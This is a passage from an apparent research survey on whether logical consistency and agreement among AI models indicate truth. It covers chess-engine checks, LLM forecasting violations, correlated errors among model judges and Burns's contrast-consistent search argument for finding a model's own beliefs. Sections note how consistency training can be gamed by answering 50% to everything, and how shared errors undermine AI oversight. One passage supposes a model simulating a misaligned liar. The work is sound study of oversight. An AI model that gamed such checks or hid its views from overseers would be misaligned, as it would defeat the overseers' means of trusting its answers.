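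The theorems about contrast-consistent search also produced a power of two, but the loss they studied ignored connections between questions. The rules here connect the questions as tightly as logic permits, and all 2ⁿ sets remain. Only information from outside logic, such as the fact that A is true, can eliminate any of them.

Checks based on the rules of probability have the same limitation. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Because these forecasts describe a possible world, no bettor could guarantee a profit against them, however many events the questions covered.

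In practice, passing a check doesn't even establish full consistency. Dragonevskiy points out that checking a large set of probabilities for full consistency is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A real test covers only the rules and questions that someone chose to include.

### Leela and the rotated chessboard

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested whether consistency checks find mistakes in systems that outperform people. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess engine that rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

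Fluri and colleagues used four rules that an amateur player can verify:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the evaluation.
- Swapping the set-ups of White and Black should give an equivalent position.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should barely change its evaluation.

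They tested the rotation rule on 200,000 randomly generated positions and each of the other rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table shows the share of positions where the evaluation changed by more than each amount.

| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
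| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped set-ups | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large violations were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Longer searches reduced violations, but slowly. With eight times as much search, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%.

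Fluri and colleagues then compared random sampling with an adversarial search, in which a genetic algorithm repeatedly altered and combined the boards that gave the largest discrepancies. They tested 50,000 positions with each method. Random sampling found discrepancies above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the adversarial search found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. The adversarial search found fewer discrepancies above 0.05 (in about 9% of positions, against 15% for random sampling), as expected, because it looks for large ones. The 0.3% bound calculated earlier therefore applies only to questions that resemble the random sample, and an opponent looking for weaknesses will choose different ones.

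### Knowledge without consistency

A set of answers must be consistent to be entirely true, but a system can know a great deal and still contradict itself. Consistency is therefore not necessary for knowledge, although Dragonevskiy and some others describe it as necessary but not sufficient.

If a system answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors are independent, it breaks the negation rule whenever it gets exactly one of a question and its negation wrong. This happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of pairs. A system that is right only 1% of the time has the same violation rate, and one that is always wrong has a rate of zero. Choosing the system with the fewest violations could therefore mean choosing the one that is always wrong.

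Chess engines of similar strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another superhuman engine, Stockfish, and adjusted how long each searched until it played about as well as Leela. One version evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules that human experts designed. The neural version was less consistent. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after a recommended move in 5.1% of positions, about three times the handcrafted version's 1.6%.

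The handcrafted version needed about fifty times as much search to reach that strength, and the extra search may explain its consistency. With its search cut to match the neural version's, it played much worse than the neural version, and its violations rose to roughly the neural version's level or higher. This rise was not guaranteed, since a weak player can also "fail consistently".

A failed check is therefore a reason to distrust particular answers, and possibly to keep the system away from decisions where a rare blunder would do serious harm. It doesn't show that the system is generally ignorant, since Leela contradicts itself and still plays chess better than any human.

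### Forecasts, bail decisions and a prompt that fixed one rule

Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long outdated. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9% of pairs and gave clearly different answers to paraphrases of 12.5% of questions. On 16% of questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as a world record, its forecasts for successive years moved in the wrong direction too often.

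GPT-4's worst result was on Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). It strongly violated this rule on 58.8% of the sets of questions. The figure looks worse than it is because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counted as a strong violation. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in a separate test that repeated identical questions.

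They next tried to make the models more consistent by prompting them to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The table gives the share of strong violations before and after.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
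| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 almost stopped violating the negation rule, but it did slightly worse on the other two. On the Bayes test, it made only five more violations across 51 sets of questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo improved. The results show that an improvement on one rule need not carry over to others, though they don't show that fixing one rule damages others. This matters because nobody can test or train a system on every rule. A similar prompt aimed at paraphrases did not clearly improve even the paraphrase results.

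The legal tests produced fewer contradictions. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was made worse. They suspect that the rate was low because each case had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. Such a rule can produce consistent decisions even if it is legally unsound.

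They also tested a smaller language model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict, but when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. The model's apparent consistency therefore depended heavily on which fact they paraphrased.

### Newer models

More capable models still contradict themselves. Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on pairs of opposite questions derived from prediction markets. They counted a violation when the model's two answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance. By this standard, o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs.

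Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked every model for the probabilities of 14 related events about the stock's return the next day, with each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that in an average set, at least one of Mistral's 14 forecasts was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more, while the minimum for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.2 points.

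Even GPT-OSS-120B became more inconsistent when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and much more so when the user offered a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Randomness contributed little, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model may reason better when it sees how the events are related, or it may adjust its numbers until they add up, which would make them consistent without making them much more accurate. An overseer who wants violations to reveal errors should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions.

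*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favorable results, rating most of the models it tested as excellent at following two rules, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Those rules compare possible outcomes of the same event, which is easier than keeping forecasts consistent across days or stocks. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was more inconsistent when questions linked two days or two stocks.

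### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency could still be useful evidence if more accurate systems tend to be more consistent. Forecasting is a good place to test this, because the outcomes eventually become known. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

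Paleka and colleagues compared up to 15 combinations of model and prompt on questions from prediction markets and questions they generated from news articles. The table gives some of the correlations between violations and Brier scores. A value near 1 means forecasters with more violations were less accurate. For comparison, the last row uses the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

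| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Violations of the conditional probability rule predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. But on the news questions, forecasters that violated the negation rule more often tended to be slightly more accurate. All the rules combined predicted accuracy only a little better than the knowledge test did, though a second way of measuring violations gave stronger combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers accept that part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few forecasters and many were built on the same models.

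Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship, with a correlation of 0.91 between the models' rankings on consistency and accuracy. But the models' inconsistency differed by a factor of about 100, while their accuracy differed fairly little, with Brier scores all between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns during training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

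Training a model for accuracy doesn't necessarily make it more consistent on every rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that learned from the outcomes of past forecasts. Its consistency violations fell by 15% overall, but its violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

### Making forecasts agree

A correlation between consistency and accuracy doesn't show that increasing consistency would increase accuracy. But a mathematical result, which Dragonevskiy extends from earlier work, gives reason to hope that it would. Moving an inconsistent set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduces the total squared error in every possible world.

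In the earlier football example, a system gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. The table compares the forecasts' total squared error before and after this correction.

| What happens to Argentina | Before (50%, 40%) | After (45%, 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the tournament | 0.610 | 0.605 |
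| Survives the group stage but does not win | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Goes out in the group stage | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee applies to the total, so an individual forecast can still get worse. If Argentina goes out in the group stage, the squared error of the forecast that it would advance rises from 0.160 to 0.203. The improvement in the total can also be very small, as in two of the three cases.

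Paleka and colleagues tried a related repair on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program also asked the negated question, adjusted the two forecasts until they were consistent, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original. After four levels of this procedure, violations of the negation rule fell from 43% to 9% of pairs. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and violations of a rule about "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%. The model may have been worse at negated questions, so that mixing in those answers spoiled its better ones. Using paraphrases instead of negations improved the Brier score to 0.175. The researchers concluded that forcing consistency did not reliably improve accuracy.

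Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a similar split with a more capable forecaster, which used GPT-5.1 and searched the web for news. Two of the methods they tried removed every violation they measured. The first, moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set, improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The second, having a language model without special training revise them, worsened it by 4.0%. Two sets of forecasts can therefore pass the same checks perfectly even when one is more accurate than the original forecasts and the other is less accurate.

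Their best method was to train a model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, although 10 to 18% of the inconsistency remained. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, about the same as from the simple adjustment. They had also trained the model on questions with known outcomes. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from better use of evidence rather than from consistency itself.

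Training for consistency is riskier when consistency becomes too large a part of the goal. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could satisfy several of their consistency rules by answering 50% to everything. Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions and penalized it whenever a bettor could guarantee a profit from its answers. The contradictions nearly vanished, but two of the four runs fell to chance level on simple reasoning questions. Failed runs either gave every claim a 50% chance or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

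Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements of known truth stabilized eight of ten later runs. The penalty used correct labels, which overseers do not have for the questions they most need to check. This evidence comes from a single preprint about small models.

### Errors that a model repeats

The forecasting studies report correlations across systems, but an overseer usually has one system and wants to know which of its answers to trust. A common method is to ask the same question several times and treat stable answers as more reliable.

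Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this method misses. For each question, they took a model's default answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions with known answers.

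In larger models, errors that varied between samples became much less common, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors that vary and 100 self-consistent ones. Repeating the questions can expose two-thirds of its errors. If a larger model makes 50 that vary and 100 self-consistent ones, it is more accurate, but repeating the questions can expose only a third of its errors.

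Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to guessing and sometimes worse. Probes they trained on the models' activations with correct labels did better, but were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors than errors that varied.

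Asking logically related questions is a stronger test than repeating the same one. It might have exposed contradictions in some of these cases, but Tan and colleagues did not try it. A mistaken belief that a model applies everywhere would still go undetected by both tests, for the reason given in the counting argument.

Different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the two models' answers could therefore expose many errors that asking either model the same question repeatedly would miss.

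## When agreement between sources is evidence of truth

Two models that make different mistakes will rarely agree on a wrong answer, so an answer they share is more likely to be right. If they learned the same mistake from the same source, their agreement on it is no evidence that it is right. Philosophers have long studied this problem and have worked out fairly exactly when agreement counts as evidence.

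### Agreeing witnesses

Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The philosopher Erik Olsson describes two objections to it in his encyclopedia entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2003, revised 2025). The isolation objection is that fit is a relation among beliefs, so it need not reveal anything about the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that many belief systems can be equally coherent and yet incompatible. For example, *n* independent true-or-false claims have 2ⁿ consistent sets of answers, and no two of those sets can both be entirely correct.

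In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave an example in which coherence seems to be evidence of truth. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. If the story is true, they could agree because each is reporting what happened. If they were making it up, each could have chosen from a huge number of stories, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all chose the same one.

Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, considers a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose every witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of his guilt to 30%. A second who independently names him raises it to 62%, and a third to 86%. Independent agreement can therefore make a fairly strong case even when each witness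 is usually wrong.

Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility for their agreement to be evidence of truth. Laurence BonJour disagreed in a 1985 defence of coherentism. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth as the only available explanation, and "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If BonJour is right, an overseer could get good evidence from individually worthless sources by collecting enough of them.

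Michael Huemer in 1997 and, more generally, Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argued that this is impossible. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the reports of two witnesses that A is true. The witnesses are conditionally independent if

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

In words, once the truth about A is fixed, the first report carries no further information about what the second witness will say. Good witnesses can still agree often under this condition, because they are reporting the same fact. By Bayes' rule, the odds that A is true after both reports are

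odds(A | E₁, E₂) = odds(A) × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)].

Each ratio in brackets has the same role as the ratio *a*/*b* for a grader's approval. If a single report would leave the probability of A unchanged, its ratio is 1, and the product of any number of such ratios is also 1. A witness who picks one of the ten suspects at random names Smith 10% of the time, whether or not Smith is guilty. Even if ten such witnesses all named Smith, the probability of his guilt would stay at 10%, because their agreement would be just as unlikely if he were guilty as if he were innocent.

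Agreement is therefore evidence when each source is somewhat reliable on its own and the sources are conditionally independent. Defenders of BonJour have questioned how both conditions are defined. Huemer now rejects his own earlier proof and prefers a different definition of independence, though Olsson points out that the usual one has proved useful across philosophy and computer science. Roche suggests that BonJour meant only that a single report leaves the claim with a 50% probability. If the probability of Smith's guilt starts at 10%, two such reports would raise it to 90%. But a report that raises it from 10% to 50% is already strong evidence, so this reading does not show that agreement between worthless witnesses is evidence.

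### Why more coherence can mean less probability

Even when both conditions hold, the more coherent of two stories is not always the more probable one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that the reliability of the witnesses can determine which of two sets of claims is more likely to be true. The example below illustrates this with two stories, each consisting of three claims, with a different witness reporting each claim.

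| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one is false | 10% | 0% |
| Exactly two are false | 0% | 90% |
| All three are false | 80% | 0% |
| Chance that all are true after three weak reports | 40% | 31% |
| Chance that all are true after three strong reports | 95% | 98% |

Here, a weak report is twice as likely if its claim is true as if it is false, and a strong report is twenty times as likely. Weak witnesses favor Story A because the main alternative is that all three claims are false, and three weak reports together count heavily against that. With strong witnesses, the main alternative is that exactly one claim is false, and only one report counts against that.

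A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims and their initial probabilities ranks the two stories the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Olsson (2005) proved a related result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. For any measure of coherence that varies at all in this situation, there are cases where higher coherence goes with a lower probability of truth.

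These results rule out a general rule that more coherence means more truth, even when the sources are equally reliable, but they don't contradict Lewis. Coherence and truth may still go together most of the time in practice. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, which Olsson also reports, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one under almost all the established measures of coherence.

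### Recovering accuracy without an answer key

If the sources do meet both conditions, their agreement can reveal how accurate each of them is. Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Their accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃, their errors are independent, and each judge errs equally often on true and false items. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at the rate

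a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three agreement rates are a₁₂ = 0.74, a₁₃ = 0.66 and a₂₃ = 0.62. An overseer without an answer key sees only these rates. To work backwards, let d = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. The equation then simplifies to

2a₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂,

and the same holds for the other pairs. The observed rates give d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32 and d₂d₃ = 0.24. The overseer can now isolate the first judge:

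d₁² = (d₁d₂ × d₁d₃) / d₂d₃ = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

If d₁ is 0.8, then d₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Converting back with p = (1 + d)/2 gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which are exactly right.

But d₁ could also be −0.8, since its square is 0.64 too. The accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the judges would agree exactly as often as before. To rule this out, we have to assume that at least one judge is better than chance. The positive products then imply that the other two are as well.

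The assumption that sources are better than chance can fail. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models' average accuracies ranged from 10% to 28%, far worse than flipping a coin. If their errors had been independent, an overseer who assumed they were better than chance would have inferred from their agreement that they were 72% to 90% accurate.

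The method has more general versions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a similar product structure to estimate the accuracies of many classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) extends the equations to three independent judges who may err more often on one kind of item than on the other. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical rules, such as the rule that an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real data sets.

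### Three copies of one source

Now suppose the three judges have no knowledge of their own. Each copies its answers from a single source that is right 70% of the time, and each independently miscopies 2% of them. A judge is right if it correctly copies a right answer or miscopies a wrong one, so its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692.

Two judges agree when both copy their source correctly or both miscopy it, which happens 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of the time. All three pairs have this rate, so d² = 2 × 0.9608 − 1 = 0.9216 and d = 0.96. The formula therefore gives an accuracy of (1 + 0.96)/2 = 98%, which is how often the judges copy their source correctly. Their true accuracy is 69.2%.

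A majority vote among the copies doesn't help much, because it removes the slips but keeps the source's errors. The vote would be right 69.95% of the time, whereas a vote among three independent judges with 98% accuracy would be right 99.9% of the time. Asking more questions wouldn't help either. If half the correct answers are "yes" and the source errs equally often on "yes" and "no" items, the copies produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as those independent judges would.

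The underlying problem is that dependence between errors adds unknowns. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) counts the unknowns for thirteen classifiers. There are thirteen error rates if the classifiers err independently, but 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 if any group of them may err together, which is more than the available equations can determine.

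Judges can also violate independence without copying anyone. Suppose three judges are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, where their errors are independent. Their true accuracy is 80%. Each pair agrees on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, so the formula gives *d* = √0.52 ≈ 0.72, which implies an accuracy of 86%. The estimate is too high because the judges' errors are all on the hard questions, which makes them agree more often than independent judges with 80% accuracy would.

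*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points to a possible warning sign, an accuracy estimate that contains an unresolved square root, such as √0.52. Such an estimate can't be exactly right, because a judge's accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of two whole numbers. The copying judges would not trigger this warning, because √0.9216 is exactly 0.96.

### Shared errors between language models

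Language models from different companies learn from overlapping data and by similar methods, even though they don't copy one another's answers during a test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

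The random-choice baseline understates how often unrelated models would pick the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. This makes little difference to an overseer, since models that all pick the same plausible wrong option still agree on a false answer. The answer format does affect how much errors overlap. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between Llama's and Qwen's errors, but their models wrote their own answers, so there were many more ways to be wrong. Their test was also stricter, because it counted a shared error only if Llama gave it consistently.

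Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

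where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies. Among 130 models, similarity to models of comparable accuracy from other developers rose with capability.

Shared errors can also distort grading. When Goel and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, the grades were biased toward models similar to the grader. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

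Combining many answers should cancel out errors if the errors are independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 answers to each question from each of five models and tried five ways of combining the 125 votes. No method consistently improved accuracy across four sets of questions, though each set had only 35 to 100 questions, so the study could have missed small gains. On a separate set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

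Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models contains. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors, the effective number of independent judges is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above about 2.6 (1/0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting some judges more than others recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to dependence. Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on how two sentences relate, so some of the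 shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

The newest results concern much more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The table compares three of their panels with Kohli's.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
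| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. How hard the questions were for the small models explained almost none of the correlation between their errors. The mixed panel contained more independent information because frontier and open models shared few errors, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5%. The effective number therefore measures how much the judges duplicate one another and does not predict the accuracy of their vote.

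*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in law. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But identifying the best model required an answer key, which an overseer may not have.

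Correlations between models' errors can overstate how much their mistakes are shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two ideal forecasters who both gave a coin toss a 50% chance would always have identical errors, so part of this correlation reflects chance events rather than shared mistakes.

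Agreement can also be a very good guide to accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models on the kind of symbols opticians use. Across eight combinations of model and setting, agreement with the most common answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. In one setting, for example, a GPT model agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%. Agreement tracked accuracy because the most common answer was usually correct. But on one chart, where every symbol faced right, the models shared a bias toward answering "right", so they would have agreed even without reading the symbols.

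### Several answers from one model

Consistency checks usually compare one model's answers to related questions, and there is much less reason to think these answers are independent than if they came from different models. Suppose someone asks a model, in separate sessions, whether a proof is valid, whether it contains a mistake and whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions. If the model misjudges a crucial step, all three answers are likely to reflect that. They share one source, the model's verdict on that step, and may disagree when the model occasionally fails to express it. High consistency would then show that the model expresses its verdict reliably, whether or not the verdict is right.

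*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs of one model with runs of different models. Errors correlated at 0.68 on average within a model and 0.40 between models, so ten runs of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The models were small, and the questions targeted common misconceptions, which may have raised both correlations. The researchers also repeated the same questions instead of asking related ones, so their results support the argument only indirectly.

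Making a model's answers more random does not solve the problem, because it adds independent mistakes without adding independent knowledge. When Begin and colleagues raised the randomness setting of a Llama model from 0.7 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 70% to 62%.

Answers to related questions are closer to independent when they depend on facts that the model learned separately. If a model gives a scientist's year of birth, year of death and age at death, three unrelated mistakes would rarely be consistent with each other, so a consistent set is some evidence that all three are right. Lewis's argument applies here because there are many possible false stories. But a model that remembers two of the figures can calculate the third, which then adds no independent support, and the answers alone don't show whether this happened.

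Researchers could measure the correlations between models only because they already had the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share, before relying on the judges' agreement elsewhere.

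## The assumption that few features resemble truth

Agreement between answers is evidence of truth when their errors are independent, but a single model's answers often come from one source. Another argument for inferring truth from consistency is that few features inside a model are consistent in the way truth is. If only a handful pass the checks, an overseer could list them and work out which one is the model's own view.

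Collin Burns, who led the original work on CCS, made this argument in 2022. He expected a superhuman model to represent both its own view and what people believe. He thought CCS might find the latter, so he did not claim that it would find the model's view directly. He planned to use consistency to produce a short list and then use other information to choose from it.

### Burns's argument

Burns imagined a future language model that predicts text so well that it knows things no human does. He assumed that it does not try to disguise its activations. A truth-like feature is one that satisfies the same consistency rules as truth, and his argument makes four claims about such features:

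1. The model consistently represents only a few of them.
2. Researchers can find and list them all, using something like CCS.
3. One of them is the model's own view of what is true.
4. Researchers can tell which one it is without using labels.

Burns supported the first claim by arguing that models compute what helps them predict text. Knowing whether a statement is true, or whether a person would think so, often helps, but knowing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so rarely does. Burns expected a model to work that out only if the prompt mentioned Gates.

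To support the third claim, Burns described a prompt that lists very hard questions with their correct answers and ends with a new question. A good predictor should give the correct answer if it can produce it, because the text has been accurate so far. Burns argued that the model must therefore represent whether a text is accurate, much as current models represent whether a review is positive. He put the probability that future models will represent truth in this way at 75 to 80%, although most of that probability depended on researchers being able to adjust the prompt or the training.

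Picking one feature out of *N* takes log₂*N* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking from 8 features takes 3 bits, and picking from 1,024 takes 10. Burns usually imagined needing between 1 and 3 bits, and thought that even 10 would not change the problem much.

### Choosing from the list

In the simplest case, the list contains only two features, one for the model's view and one for what a human would say. Burns proposed comparing them on questions that no human can answer. The human feature should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while the model's should give probabilities near 0 or 100%, so the more confident feature would be the model's.

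This relies on the human feature indicating uncertainty where people lack knowledge. But people often have firm opinions about things they cannot know, and a feature that tracks those opinions would indicate confidence too.

Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned system, one with harmful goals, would say. Suppose researchers have found one feature for the misaligned system's answers and another for the model's own view, but don't know which is which. The two features disagree exactly where the misaligned system would lie. Burns guessed that a model has to represent which answers are lies in order to simulate a liar. If so, the activations behind the liar's answers should predict the disagreements better than the activations behind the honest answers. He offered this as a rough sketch and assumed that the simulated liar would not adapt to the test.

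Counting bits can understate how many questions overseers need to pick out the feature that tracks truth. Suppose overseers know the answers to some questions, and each wrong feature on the list independently gets a share *d* of them wrong. After *k* questions, the share of wrong features that remain is (1 − d)ᵏ. If the list has 1,023 wrong features and *d* is 50%, ten questions leave about one of them. If *d* is 1%, it takes about 690 questions to do the same. If *d* is zero, no number of questions is enough. This could happen with a feature that tracks what the best-informed people believe, because it could be wrong only on questions people can't check.

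### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

People who hope to find truth by consistency may be relying on any of three assumptions, which can be true or false separately.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Truth is the most salient feature | A single search finds something else |
| Truth has few rivals | The list is too long to examine |
| The list is complete | The model's own view may not be on it |

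Anyone who runs CCS once and trusts the result assumes that truth is the most salient feature. The banana experiments showed that this assumption can fail. Burns's argument doesn't depend on it, because the model's view could be the fifth feature that researchers find. But his argument does require that only a few features resemble truth and that researchers find all of them.

Finding all the truth-like features is difficult even if there are only two. Burns suggested finding one and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it. But the model's view and the human view would agree on most ordinary questions. If the answer is "yes" half the time under each view and the two views agree on 95% of questions, their correlation is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. A search that found the human view first and then required a correlation near zero would miss the model's view.

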